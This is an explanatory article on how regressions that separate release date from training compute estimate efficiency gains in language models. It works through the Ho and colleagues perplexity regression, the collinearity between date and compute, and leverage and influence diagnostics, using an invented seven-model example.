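# Influential models in regressions that separate release date from training compute

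## How efficiency gains are estimated by comparing models across years

A language model is a program that predicts text by assigning a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. Developers produce one mainly through pretraining, a long run in which an optimisation procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to improve its predictions on an enormous body of text. Any later training, such as training to follow instructions or reason at length, is called post-training. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) that a training run uses. Because it varies between models by many powers of ten, researchers nearly always work with its logarithm.

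Researchers usually measure a pretrained model by its loss on a test text. The loss L is the average, over all positions in the text, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the loss. A model with a perplexity of 20 is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing at random among 20 equally likely tokens, and its loss is ln 20, or about 3.0. Lower is better for both. As developers add parameters, training text and compute, loss falls along a fairly smooth curve, and researchers call the formulas for such curves scaling laws.

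Two models trained with the same compute can perform differently if they come from different years, because the later one usually benefits from better architectures, optimisers and training text. Researchers measure this advantage by estimating how much compute older training methods would have needed to match the newer model, which they call effective compute. When methods improve enough to halve the operations needed to reach a given loss, the same physical compute provides twice the effective compute. The time this takes is the efficiency doubling time.

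Forecasts of AI progress depend heavily on the estimated yearly gain in efficiency. Forecasters often estimate how much compute a future capability would need and when developers will have it, and the date moves closer if the requirement shrinks every year. In a newsletter post on software progress, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, gives the example of Ajeya Cotra's "bioanchors" forecast of human-level AI. Its original median date was around 2050, perhaps more than a decade too late, because Cotra had assumed too little progress in efficiency. The estimate also matters for how soon a laboratory with a smaller budget can catch up with a leader, and for whether AI systems that do AI research would set off a runaway acceleration. Several analyses of that last question used an efficiency gain of 3× a year, which came from the regression described below.

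### The regression

The most obvious way to measure efficiency is to fix a level of performance and look for later models that reach it with less compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to three reference models. The compute needed halved every 14.9 months at the performance level of Megatron-LM, every 5.9 months at GPT-2's, and every 6.9 months at Gopher's. The estimated halving time therefore varies by a factor of 2.5 depending on the reference model, and few later models had both a matching score and a known compute figure. The paper's preferred method is to fit one equation to all its models at once.

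They began with a scaling law from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), the work behind the model Chinchilla:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training set. E is the irreducible loss, which remains at any scale because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the error from the model's finite size, and the third is the error from finite data. The exponents α and β set how fast these errors shrink.

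So far the equation contains no date. Ho and colleagues brought one in by letting each parameter and each token count for more as the years pass:

N_eff = N × exp[g_N (Y − Y₀)]

D_eff = D × exp[g_D (Y − Y₀)]

Y is the publication date in years, fractions included, and Y₀ is a reference year. A model of a given size from 2023 then has the loss that a larger model would have had with the methods of Y₀. Putting the effective quantities into the scaling law gives

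L = E + (A / N^α_param) × exp[−α_year (Y − Y₀)] + (B / D^β_data) × exp[−β_year (Y − Y₀)]

where g_N = α_year / α_param and g_D = β_year / β_data. Two of the coefficients, α_param and β_data, measure what scale buys at a fixed date. The other two, α_year and β_year, measure what a later date buys at a fixed scale.

The regression uses publication date as a crude proxy for the quality of methods. It assigns the same efficiency to any two models published on the same date, which the later Epoch AI post calls clearly false because some laboratories have better algorithms and data than others. It also assumes that efficiency improves at a constant rate over the whole period. The year coefficients capture anything that lets a model do more with the same N and D, including both better algorithms and cleaner training text, so "algorithmic progress" is a somewhat loose name for what they measure.

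The doubling time follows in two lines. Effective data have doubled once the exponential factor equals 2, that is, when (β_year / β_data) × T_D = ln 2. Hence

T_D = (β_data / β_year) × ln 2, and likewise T_N = (α_param / α_year) × ln 2.

Each is a ratio, with the effect of scale on top and the effect of time underneath. To get from parameters and data to compute, Ho and colleagues used the approximation C ≈ 6ND, about six operations per parameter per token. Effective compute is then 6 × N_eff × D_eff. When two exponentials multiply, their growth rates add, so g_C = g_N + g_D, and because a doubling time is ln 2 divided by a growth rate,

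1 / T_C = 1 / T_N + 1 / T_D.

Suppose that effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12. Effective compute would double every 8 months, faster than either.

Unlike this equation, the final fitted one omits E, which could not be estimated precisely from the data, and gives each benchmark its own A and B while keeping one set of exponents and year coefficients for all. It was chosen from about 90 specifications by leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each model from a fit to all the others and scores the predictions. It had an R² of around 0.91 on the left-out models. A specification with separate rates of progress for each benchmark scored slightly better, but it has more parameters and yields no single doubling time.

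### The data and the two sets of results

Ho and colleagues collected more than 400 models from some 200 papers and evaluated 25 models themselves. They used three benchmarks, Penn Treebank, WikiText-2 and WikiText-103. The last two consist of Wikipedia articles and share a test set. They could use a model only if its perplexity, publication date, parameter count and training-set size were all available, which left about 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They also excluded some kinds of model they expected to scale differently, including those that look up text during prediction and those that learn from the outputs of a larger model.

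Most of these models are not well known. Around 80% of those with a known compute figure used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, when frontier budgets were estimated at about 10^25 FLOP. Over half of them (127, against 103 transformers) are not transformers, which have dominated the field since 2017, but mostly older recurrent networks such as the LSTM. Few of the models date from before 2017.

Some papers report a whole family of models (one contributed 14), and near-duplicates make a dataset look more informative than it is. The main fit therefore includes at most three models per paper. This limit removed roughly 50 more models, or about 35 by the appendix's count, so the headline numbers are based on fewer than 200 models.

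The March 2024 preprint estimated that effective compute doubled every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3. The interval covers the middle 95% of the estimates obtained by refitting the equation to 100 random resamples of the data, a method called bootstrapping. At a doubling time of 8.4 months, the compute needed to reach a fixed loss falls by a factor of about 2.7 a year. Pooling the ten specifications that predicted best gave a doubling time of 7.8 months. Epoch AI, where most of the team were based, rounded the result to 8 months in its summary, with a range of 5 to 14, and compared it with the two-year doubling of Moore's law.

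Later that year a revised text of *Algorithmic progress in language models* by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues appeared in the proceedings of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The preferred equation was the same but the median was now 6.1 months, a factor of about 3.9 a year. The abstract still gives "approximately every 8 months", which fits the pooled figure of 7.5 better than the preferred one. The two versions also quote different kinds of interval in their main text, 95% in the preprint and mostly 90% at NeurIPS, so a reader who compares only the headlines will underestimate how much the uncertainty grew. A footnote in the later version makes a fairer comparison possible:

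| | Preprint, March 2024 | NeurIPS text |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred equation, median | 8.4 months | 6.1 months |
| 95% interval | 4.5 to 14.3 | 2.4 to 14.8 |
| 90% interval | not reported | 3.3 to 11.3 |
| Pooled specifications, median | 7.8 months | 7.5 months |
| 95% interval | 1.5 to 17.6 | 0.9 to 24.6 |
| 90% interval | not reported | 1.7 to 22.5 |

The NeurIPS text contains two inconsistencies. The legend of the figure that plots the two distributions lists medians of 6.1 months for the pooled estimate and 7.5 for the preferred equation. These are almost certainly swapped, because the running text, the footnote and a separate calculation in an appendix all give 6.1 for the preferred equation. The pooled interval of 1.7 to 22.5 months is labelled a 95% interval in the results section but a 90% interval in the abstract and an appendix. The 90% label is more likely to be right, since the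 footnote gives a wider range for the same estimate.

Ho and colleagues give two reasons for the changes. They went through the data again and corrected errors, though they do not list which entries they corrected. They also changed how they pool results. In the preprint they pooled the ten best combinations of equation and regularisation strength (regularisation is a penalty that holds coefficients near zero), so one equation could enter several times. In the later version each equation enters once, at its best strength. This second change affects only the pooled figure, so the move from 8.4 to 6.1 months in the preferred equation must come mostly or wholly from the corrected data. Ho and colleagues call this move well within the uncertainty they had already stated.

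The NeurIPS estimate of 6.1 months lies inside the preprint's interval, but the coefficients show more clearly what changed. Effective data grows at a yearly rate of β_year divided by β_data. In the preprint these were 0.036 and 0.040, which gives a rate of 0.90. In the NeurIPS version they were 0.038 and 0.030, which gives 1.27. Parameters add almost nothing in either version (0.06 a year in the preprint, −0.01 in the NeurIPS version). Adding the two rates and converting gives doubling times of 8.7 and 6.6 months, close to the published medians, which need not match exactly because they come from the bootstrap. β_year hardly changed, while β_data fell by a quarter, so the estimate of progress over time got faster mainly because the estimated return to scale got smaller. The standard error on β_data is about 0.01 in both versions, so a shift of this size is not surprising.

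Differences of this size matter in extrapolation. Over the nine years from 2014 to 2023, a doubling time of 8.4 months compounds to a gain of about 7,400×, and one of 6.1 months to more than 200,000×. The paper extrapolates a gain of 22,000×, which corresponds to the 7.5-month figure, but notes that it does not directly observe a gain of even 10,000× anywhere in the dataset.

The estimate has since moved a little further. After a data update, Epoch AI now lists it as 3× a year, with a 95% interval of 1.5× to 64×. Epoch AI also notes that Parker Whitfill found a bug in the code that did not change the numbers much. That post's writer, who also worked on the 2024 paper, guesses that progress in all training, including post-training, is about 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×.

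### A one-line version

For teaching purposes the whole apparatus shrinks to a single line:

ln L = a − β ln C − γY

This equation simplifies the published one by merging parameters and data into training compute C, dropping the irreducible loss, and using one constant a in place of the separate constants for each benchmark. The two quantities that matter for the argument are the compute slope β, now without a subscript, and the time coefficient γ. At a fixed release date, 1% more compute lowers the loss by about β per cent. γ is the proportional fall in loss from one more year at fixed compute.

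To find the doubling time, hold the loss constant and let a year pass. The term γY has grown by γ, so β ln C can shrink by γ, and ln C by γ/β. Compute has halved when ln C has dropped by ln 2, and therefore

T = (β / γ) × ln 2.

If β = 0.05, which is roughly the slope that Ho and colleagues derive from their fit, and γ = 0.052, then ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%, and a year of better methods lowers it by about 5%. Efficiency then doubles every 0.67 years, or 8 months. Changing only β to 0.04 shortens the doubling time to 6.4 months, while changing only γ to 0.04 lengthens it to 10.4 months. A change of about 0.01 in either coefficient therefore shifts the estimate by about two months.

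Ho and colleagues fit an equation similar to this line, using total compute and date with an irreducible loss added, and rejected it. It gave a compute slope of only 0.004 (95% interval 0.002 to 0.012) and doubling times of one to five months, which they found implausible. They objected that such an equation ignores the balance between parameters and data. It predicts that a model with one parameter and 10^24 tokens would do as well as one with 10^12 of each, which is absurd, and the ratio of tokens to parameters in their dataset spans more than five powers of ten. They also objected to the shape of the curve. If parameters (N) and data (D) grow together, a term in their product falls faster than a sum of separate terms with the same exponent, so the fit compensates with a smaller exponent. This effect alone should roughly halve the exponent, so it can hardly be the only reason the slope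 is 0.004.

Both versions of the paper also state that the compute-only equation predicts held-out models far worse than any other equation tested. This is true of the preprint, where its mean squared error was 0.72, against about 0.05 for the preferred equation. It is not true of the NeurIPS version, where the error is 0.055, against 0.047 to 0.048, and the compute-only equation does better than the two scaling laws without a time term that were kept for comparison. The equation still has odd coefficients and ignores the balance between N and D, which are good reasons not to read actual doubling times off it.

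The line keeps the central feature of the published regression, which is that β and γ are both estimated from the same set of models, in which later models tend to be larger. Ho and colleagues list this among the limitations of their data, because better methods and larger training runs arrived together, making it hard to say how much each contributed.

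## Why release date and compute are hard to tell apart

Two explanatory variables are collinear when they move together so closely that a regression cannot easily separate their effects. Release date and training compute are nearly collinear because developers have increased training compute at a fairly steady exponential rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which tries to trace efficiency gains to individual innovations, relies on an exponential relationship between time and compute among notable models. On a plot of log compute against date, this growth is a straight line, called the compute trend. An on-trend model used about as much compute as its release date predicts. An off-trend model is far from the line, either below it (small but recent) or above it (large but early).

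*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability. The scores rise roughly in a straight line with release date, and also with log training compute. Either plot would look the same whether the improvement came from extra compute, better methods, or any mix of the two. A footnote in the paper describes this correlation as a common problem for work on algorithmic progress.

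### What models on the trend can measure

The one-line regression was ln L = a − β ln C − γY. Suppose that every model in a dataset lies exactly on the compute trend and that log compute grows by g a year, so that ln C = ln C₀ + gY. Substituting this into the regression gives

ln L = (a − β ln C₀) − (βg + γ)Y.

Along the trend, loss depends on date alone, with slope βg + γ. This slope is the total yearly gain, which is the gain from a year's growth in compute (βg) plus the gain from a year of better methods (γ). A regression on on-trend models can estimate the sum very precisely, but it cannot separate the two parts, because every pair of β and γ with the same βg + γ predicts the same loss for every model in the dataset.

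The doubling time, (β/γ) × ln 2, depends on how the sum βg + γ is divided between compute and release date, and it can take any positive value while the sum stays fixed. In the earlier example, β was 0.05, γ was 0.052 and the doubling time was 8 months. If compute doubles every six months, a figure that Ho and colleagues cite for the deep-learning era, then g is 1.39 and the sum is about 0.121 a year. Lowering β to 0.04 with γ unchanged gave a doubling time of 6.4 months, but with data along the trend, γ has to rise to 0.066 to preserve the sum, which shortens the doubling time to 5.1 months. If β is 0.06, γ has to fall to 0.038 and the doubling time becomes 13.1 months, compared with 9.6 if only β changed. An overestimate of one coefficient therefore comes with an underestimate of the other, and both errors move the doubling time in the same direction.

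### Seven models

A small invented dataset makes the arithmetic visible. Let t be the release date in years and c the base-10 logarithm of training compute, each measured from its own average, so that zero means average. Let y be performance, with higher values better. The true relationship is

y = 10c + 5t.

Ten times the compute adds 10 points, and a year of better methods adds 5. A year of better methods is therefore equivalent to 5/10 = 0.5 powers of ten of compute. Since c counts powers of ten, the doubling time uses log₁₀ 2, or 0.301, instead of ln 2, which gives 0.301/0.5 = 0.602 years, or 7.2 months.

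| Model | Date t | Compute c | Performance y |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-trend 1 | −2 | −2 | −30 |
| On-trend 2 | −1 | −1 | −15 |
| On-trend 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| On-trend 4 | 1 | 1 | 15 |
| On-trend 5 | 2 | 2 | 30 |
| S (small but recent) | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| B (large but early) | −2 | 0 | −10 |

Compute on the trend grows tenfold a year, so g = 1 and the total gain along the trend is 10 + 5 = 15 points a year. With only the five on-trend models, a regression can estimate this total but not how it divides between compute and time. A compute slope of 14 and a time coefficient of 1 fit all five scores exactly and imply a doubling time of 50.6 months. A slope of 5 and a time coefficient of 10 also fit them exactly, but imply a doubling time of 1.8 months.

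S and B make it possible to separate the effects of release date and compute. S has the same date as the newest on-trend model but a hundredth of its compute, and it scores 20 points less, so each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points. S also has the same compute as the middle on-trend model but came out two years later, and it scores 10 points more, so each year adds 5 points. B gives the same estimates. It used a hundred times the compute of the on-trend model from its own date and scores 20 points more. It also has the same compute as the middle model but came out two years earlier, and it scores 10 points less. If the data had no error, either S or B alone would be enough to separate the two effects.

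### The part of the date that compute does not predict

A regression does not literally make these pairwise comparisons, but for the time coefficient it does something equivalent. A result known as the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem gives the procedure:

1. Regress release date on compute, and keep the residuals, the part of each model's date that its compute does not predict.
2. Regress performance on those residuals. The slope is exactly the time coefficient of the full regression.

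In the example, the slope of date on compute is Σtc / Σc² = 10/10 = 1, so the predicted date is simply c and the residual is t − c. This is zero for all five on-trend models, 2 for S and −2 for B. The time coefficient is the sum of residual times performance, divided by the sum of squared residuals:

γ = (2y_S − 2y_B) / (2² + 2²) = (y_S − y_B) / 4 = (10 + 10) / 4 = 5.

The estimated effect of time depends on only two of the seven models. These two have equal compute and were released four years apart, and the estimate is the difference in their performance divided by four.

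Statisticians have known the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem since a 1907 paper by Udny Yule, according to *The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell Theorem for Standard Errors* (2020). Ragnar Frisch and Frederick Waugh brought it into economics in 1933, during a dispute over how to handle time trends. Some economists wanted to remove the trend from each series before running a regression, and others wanted to include time as a variable. Frisch and Waugh proved that the two methods give the same coefficients. Michael Lovell extended the proof to any set of variables in 1963. Because the theorem is linear algebra, it requires no assumption about how the data came about and applies to any least-squares fit of the one-line equation, even if the equation is wrong. The published perplexity regression is nonlinear, so the argument holds only approximately for that fit.

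The on-trend models still matter for the doubling time, through the other coefficient. The equation can also take the form

y = (β + γ)c + γ(t − c).

Here c and t − c are uncorrelated, so least squares estimates their coefficients independently. The coefficient on c is the total gain along the trend, Σcy / Σc² = 150/10 = 15. S and B do not affect this total because their compute is exactly average. The on-trend models therefore determine the total, while S and B determine the time coefficient. The compute slope is the difference, 15 − 5 = 10. If the newest on-trend model had scored 4 points too high, the total would have been 15.8, the time coefficient still 5 and the compute slope 10.8, for a doubling time of 7.8 months.

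### How much precision the correlation costs

The same residuals determine how uncertain the time coefficient is. In the version given by Ding (2024), in *Linear Model and Extensions*, a textbook, the variance of a regression coefficient has two factors. For the time coefficient, with compute as the only other variable, it is

var(γ) = σ² / Σ(t − t̄)² × 1 / (1 − r²).

σ² is the variance of the scatter around the true relationship, t̄ is the average date, and r² is the squared correlation between date and compute. The first factor is the variance that the coefficient would have in a regression on date alone. It shrinks as the models spread over more years. The second factor, the variance inflation factor, is the price of having compute in the equation as well. It is 1 when date and compute are unrelated, 10 when r² is 0.9 and 100 when r² is 0.99. With perfect correlation it is infinite, which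 matches the five on-trend models and their endless supply of perfect fits.

In the seven-model example, Σt² = 18, Σc² = 10 and Σtc = 10, so r² = 100/180, or about 0.56, and the inflation factor is 2.25. The variance of the date coefficient is then 2.25σ²/18 = σ²/8, where 8 is the sum of squared date residuals, 4 from S and 4 from B. Ding proves the formula the same way, starting from the variance as σ² divided by the sum of squared residuals and using r² to express how small that sum is relative to Σt².

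Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 2 points around the true line, which is small compared with their range of 60. The standard error of the time coefficient is 2/√8, about 0.7, and a 95% interval around the true value runs from 3.6 to 6.4. If the total stays at 15, these limits correspond to doubling times of 11.4 and 4.9 months. The actual uncertainty is slightly larger because the total also has an error.

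Ding's formula requires errors that are uncorrelated and equally large for every model, but it does not require the true relationship to be linear. Several models from one laboratory that share training text and evaluation code probably violate the requirement on errors, which is one reason the perplexity study includes at most three models per paper.

Leaving out one of the variables removes the variance inflation but biases the estimate. In the example, a regression of performance on date alone gives a coefficient of 190/18, or 10.6 points a year, with a variance of σ²/18, less than half the earlier one. But this coefficient counts much of the growth in compute as an effect of time. *Two seemingly paradoxical results in linear models* (Ding, 2019) describes this as a trade-off between variance and bias. When the explanatory values are fixed, leaving out a relevant variable gives an estimate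 that varies less but centres on the wrong value. The paper also explains that experimenters seldom face this problem because random assignment makes the treatment almost uncorrelated with other variables, so adjusting for them barely increases the variance. That does not hold for date and compute, because compute budgets were not assigned to laboratories at random.

### How one wrong score becomes a larger error in the doubling time

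If S is wrongly scored 14 instead of 10 and nothing else changes, the time coefficient becomes (14 + 10)/4 = 6. The total along the trend is still 15 because S has average compute and doesn't affect it, so the compute slope falls to 15 − 6 = 9. A year of progress is now equivalent to 6/9 = 0.67 powers of ten of compute, and the doubling time is 0.301/0.67 = 0.45 years, or 5.4 months.

| | Time coefficient | Compute slope | Total | Doubling time |
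|---|---|---|---|---|
| S scores 10 (true value) | 5 | 10 | 15 | 7.2 months |
| S scores 14 | 6 | 9 | 15 | 5.4 months |
| S scores 6 | 4 | 11 | 15 | 9.9 months |

In the second row, the time coefficient is 20% too high, but the rate of progress is 33% too high (0.67 instead of 0.5). The rate is the time coefficient divided by the compute slope, and a regression that overestimates the time coefficient also underestimates the compute slope. Here the compute slope is 10% too low, so the rate is too high by a factor of 1.2/0.9, or 1.33.

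For small errors, this magnification is one plus the ratio of efficiency growth to compute growth. If βg + γ is fixed, a 1% rise in γ lowers β by γ/(βg) per cent, so γ/β rises by about 1 + γ/(βg) per cent. Here γ/β is the growth rate of efficiency and g is the growth rate of compute. The magnification is 1.5 in the example, and it would be 1.75 if efficiency doubled every 8 months and compute every 6. The estimate of algorithmic progress is therefore more sensitive to errors in γ when that progress is faster relative to compute growth.

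A mistake of this kind is also hard to notice from the quality of the fit. With S at 14, the regression still has an R² of 0.998. It misses each on-trend model by 0.6 points and both S and B by 1.4 in the same direction, although S's score is wrong by 4 and B's is exactly right. The residuals alone therefore give an analyst no reason to suspect S more than B. The regression would also predict the next on-trend model well, because it fits almost perfectly along the trend. But accurate predictions there mostly confirm the combined effect of release date and compute, which was already clear.

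The total stays exactly fixed in this example because S has average compute. An error in an off-trend model with more or less compute than average also shifts the total, but the shift is small in a dataset with many on-trend models, and the error still mostly affects the split between release date and compute.

Systematic errors can produce the same trade-off. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, analyzes a log-linear version of the perplexity regression that uses dataset size in place of compute and in which some laboratories have better methods than their models' release dates suggest. If this hidden quality is correlated with dataset size, the fitted return to data is biased. The bias is a fraction whose denominator is the residual variance of log dataset size after removing the trend over time. When nearly all models are on trend,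 the denominator is close to zero and even a weak correlation can produce a large bias. Whitfill's formulas also imply that for every unit the bias adds to the return to data, it subtracts the yearly growth of log dataset size from the estimated yearly gain.

### Why more on-trend models do not help

How much more data improves the estimate of the time coefficient depends heavily on which models are added. Suppose the example had ten copies of each on-trend model, each with its own random error, for 50 on-trend models plus the same S and B. The sum of squared dates would rise from 18 to 108, which would normally cut the variance of the time coefficient by a factor of six. But r² would also rise, from 0.56 to 0.93, and the variance inflation factor would go from 2.25 to 13.5, also a factor of six. The variance would therefore stay at σ²/8. Adding two more models like S and B instead would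 halve it.

The additional on-trend models reduce the variance of the total from σ²/10 to σ²/100 and improve the estimate of σ. Because the compute slope is the total minus the time coefficient, its standard error also falls, from 0.47σ to 0.37σ. More on-trend models can never bring it below 0.35σ, since they don't reduce the uncertainty in the time coefficient.

Actual models are scattered around the trend, so hardly any has a date residual of exactly zero. But a model's contribution to the precision of the time coefficient is proportional to the square of its residual, so models close to the trend contribute very little. A model whose date is 0.2 years away from what its compute predicts contributes 0.04, while S contributes 4, so it takes a hundred such models to supply as much information as S does alone. For estimating the time coefficient, a dataset of 200 models may therefore have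 the effective size of a much smaller one.

Researchers who fit scaling laws have the same trouble with a different pair of variables. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, examine studies that train every model with a fixed number of tokens per parameter, k, so that D = kN. If the parameter and data exponents have the same value α, the scaling law reduces to

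L = E + (A + B / k^α) / N^α.

Only the combination in brackets affects the loss, so the data determine that combination but not A or B individually. The published exponents are close but not equal, so A and B can in principle be estimated separately. In practice the fit is still very unstable, and a standard measure of the instability grows as the inverse square of the gap between the exponents. Different values of A and B fit the training runs equally well but give different predictions for models with another ratio of tokens to parameters.

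To separate the two coefficients, Kricheli and colleagues recommend spreading training runs widely over the plane of N and D. They trained about 1,900 small models, of 5 million to 77 million parameters, and compared laws fitted to runs scattered over the plane with laws fitted to runs along fixed ratios. The scattered designs predicted held-out models better in 97.3% of comparisons, across four scaling laws and five text datasets. Even among designs with fixed ratios, the distance between the smallest and largest ratio matters most, and ratios in between can add only a limited amount. Of 24 published designs that they screened, 13 fell short of their threshold for separating the coefficients. Most of these missed by less than a factor of four, which they interpret as a weakly determined split rather than a useless fit. The experiments used one architecture and one training recipe, at sizes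 far below the frontier, but the algebra does not depend on size.

The perplexity study also has a sum that the data determine better than its parts. In the preprint, neither of its two year coefficients differs significantly from zero. When Ho and colleagues refitted the equation to 1,000 resamples of the data, a high value of one coefficient tended to come with a low value of the other, and their sum was positive in 95.2% of cases. The study can therefore report a usable interval for effective compute but not for effective parameters or effective data separately. Splitting the total gain between compute and time raises the same problem. Researchers studying the history of language models can't train the missing runs, as they could in a scaling-law experiment, so they have to rely on the off-trend models that laboratories happened to build.

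### What small recent models and large early models contribute

In the formula (y_S − y_B)/4, S and B have equal weight and opposite signs, so overestimating S's performance makes progress look faster, and overestimating B's by the same amount makes it look slower. If a flaw in the benchmark raised both scores by 4 points, the errors would cancel and both coefficients would keep their true values. Anything that affects small recent models and large early models differently changes the estimate.

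S shows what recent methods achieve with little compute, and B shows what old methods achieve with a lot of it. One time coefficient can represent both only if better methods multiply effective compute by the same factor at every scale, and there are reasons to doubt this. Ho and colleagues note that recent innovations may bring little or no benefit to models much smaller than today's, and that older architectures such as the LSTM can be more efficient than the transformer at small scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 88% of its extrapolated efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023, measured in logarithms, to two changes whose value depends on scale: the switch from LSTMs to transformers, and the rebalancing of parameters and data that followed Chinchilla. On this view, growth in compute may have produced much of what looks like progress over time.

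Models on the trend cannot show whether a benefit grows with compute or with release date, because the two rise together along the line. S and B can resolve this only at the compute level they share. Both have c = 0 in the example, so the difference of 5 points a year between them is the gain from better methods at average compute. The newest on-trend model used a hundred times more compute. Applying the same 5 points a year there is an assumption built into the equation, and S and B provide no test of it.

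## Leverage, influence and leaving models out

When S is scored 4 points too high, the seven-model regression misses both S and B by 1.4 points, even though B's score is correct. Statisticians developed tools for this problem in the 1970s. Some measure how far a data point could move a fit, and others measure how far it actually moves the fit. Nearly all of them use quantities that an ordinary least-squares fit already produces, so they take almost no extra computation.

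### Leverage and partial leverage

Least squares makes each fitted value a weighted sum of all the observed scores. Let X be the matrix with one row per model, containing a 1 for the constant and then the model's date and compute. The fitted values are

ŷ = Hy, where H = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ.

Hoaglin and Welsch (1978), in *The Hat Matrix in Regression and ANOVA*, credit the name "hat matrix" to John Tukey. The matrix, H, turns the observed scores y into the fitted values ŷ ("y-hat"). The diagonal entry h_i of H is the leverage of model i. If the model's observed score rises by one point, its fitted value rises by h_i points. Leverage lies between 0 and 1, and the leverages add up to p, the number of fitted coefficients, so with n models the average is p/n. Hoaglin and Welsch suggest paying particular attention to any model with leverage above 2p/n.

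H does not depend on the scores. Carnegie Mellon University's *Lecture 20* (2015), a set of notes for a regression course, points out that the same explanatory variables give the same leverages whether the outcome is economic mobility or sightings of Bigfoot. A point with high leverage may leave the fit unchanged if its score agrees with the rest of the data.

In the seven-model example, compute c and the date residual d = t − c are uncorrelated, so leverage splits into three parts:

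h = 1/7 + c²/10 + d²/8.

The last part, a model's share of the sum of squared date residuals, is the partial leverage for time, and it is the part that matters for the time coefficient. Swapping date and compute in the same procedure gives the partial leverage for the compute slope.

| Model | Leverage | Partial leverage, time | Partial leverage, compute slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
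| B | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| On-trend 1 and 5 (each) | 0.54 | 0 | 0.18 |
| On-trend 2 and 4 (each) | 0.24 | 0 | 0.04 |
| On-trend 3 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |

The oldest and newest on-trend models have nearly as much leverage as S, but their leverage affects only the estimate of the total gain along the trend. Ranking the models by ordinary leverage would therefore make four look important, although only two determine the time coefficient. The rule of thumb doesn't help either, because no model reaches its threshold of 6/7, or 0.86.

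S and B have the same dates as the two ends of the trend, and average compute, so neither stands out in either variable alone. They have high leverage because they lie away from the centre in a direction in which the data vary little, and a given distance counts for more in such a direction. Hoaglin and Welsch show the same thing with ten wooden beams, whose strength they regress on specific gravity and moisture content. Denser beams tend to be drier, so the ten points form a sloping band. Beam 4 is light and dry, with neither value at the edge of its range, yet it has the highest leverage of the ten (0.604, just over the threshold of 0.6). They note that the two variables would be considerably harder to tell apart without it.

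### From leverage to influence

A model's residual r_i is its observed score minus its fitted value. Leverage makes residuals misleading, because the fit moves towards the points that have it. For every point added to S's score, the fitted value at S rises by 0.64 and the residual by only 0.36. That is why an error of 4 points left a residual of 1.43. Dividing by 1 − h_i reverses the effect exactly:

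r_S / (1 − h_S) = 1.43 / 0.357 = 4.

This quantity is the left-out error, the amount by which a regression fitted to the other six models would mispredict S. Computing it doesn't require running that regression.

The change in a coefficient follows from the same algebra. Hoaglin and Welsch give a formula for the whole set of coefficients, and for the time coefficient it reduces to

γ − γ₍₋ᵢ₎ = (d_i / Σd²) × r_i / (1 − h_i),

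where γ₍₋ᵢ₎ is the estimate without model i. The influence of a model is its weight times its left-out error. For S this is (2/8) × 4 = 1, so the time coefficient falls from 6 to 5 when S goes. An on-trend model has d = 0, and no error in its score, however large, moves the time coefficient. S would also have no influence if its score were the correct 10, because its left-out error would then be zero, although its leverage would still be 0.64.

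Statisticians call this difference DFBETA. Dividing it by the coefficient's standard error, computed with the error scale of the fit that omits the point, gives DFBETAS, which an analyst can compare across coefficients and datasets. According to SAS's *The REG Procedure*, the manual for a widely used regression program, the 1980 book by Belsley, Kuh and Welsch recommends 2 as a general cut-off and 2/√n as one adjusted for sample size. The University of Virginia Library's *Detecting Influential Points in Regression with DFBETA(S)* explains that the adjustment makes sense because the same point has less influence in a sample of 1,000 than in a sample of 100. For 200 models the adjusted cut-off is 0.14 standard errors, which is low enough to flag the relatively influential models in a dataset even if none of them changes the coefficient much.

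In the example, DFBETAS is infinite for S because the other six models fit perfectly, so the error scale is zero once S is dropped. The perfect fit is an artifact of the invented dataset. Using the error scale of the full fit avoids the problem. The standard error of the time coefficient is then 0.42, and dropping S moves the coefficient by 2.4 standard errors.

Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, had proposed a single number for the effect on all coefficients together. Cook's distance is

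D_i = (t_i² / p) × h_i / (1 − h_i).

Here t_i is the residual divided by its own standard error (a studentized residual, unrelated to the date t). Cook compares D with an F distribution. A value at the median means that dropping the point moves the estimates to the edge of their 50% joint confidence region, and Cook would like them to stay well within the 10% region whichever point is dropped. S and B each have a D of 2.4, so dropping either one moves the estimates outside the 75% region. The two end models on the trend each have 0.20, near the edge of the 10% region, and the other three have less than 0.04.

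Either a large residual or high leverage can make a point influential. Cook gives four hypothetical points with the same distance, ranging from one with a studentized residual of 1 and a leverage of 0.9 to one with a residual of 5.2 and a leverage of 0.25. In a dataset on American employment from 1947 to 1962, he finds that the most influential year is 1951, which has neither the largest residual nor the largest leverage. Cook's distance adds a point's influence on the total gain to its influence on the split between time and compute, so it can obscure the influence on the split, which is what matters here. Cook also offers a version for a single coefficient. For the time coefficient, it is 5.6 for S and B and zero for every on-trend model.

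### Dropping S, B, or both

The quantity of interest is the doubling time, which depends on both coefficients, so the most direct diagnostic is the leave-one-out refit. The analyst removes a model, fits the regression again, and recomputes the doubling time. In the example this gives:

| Left out | Time coefficient | Compute slope | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 9 | 5.4 months |
| S | 5 | 10 | 7.2 months |
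| B | 7 | 8 | 4.1 months |
| Newest on-trend model | 6 | 9.25 | 5.6 months |
| Oldest on-trend model | 6 | 8.75 | 5.3 months |
| S and B | undetermined | undetermined | undetermined |

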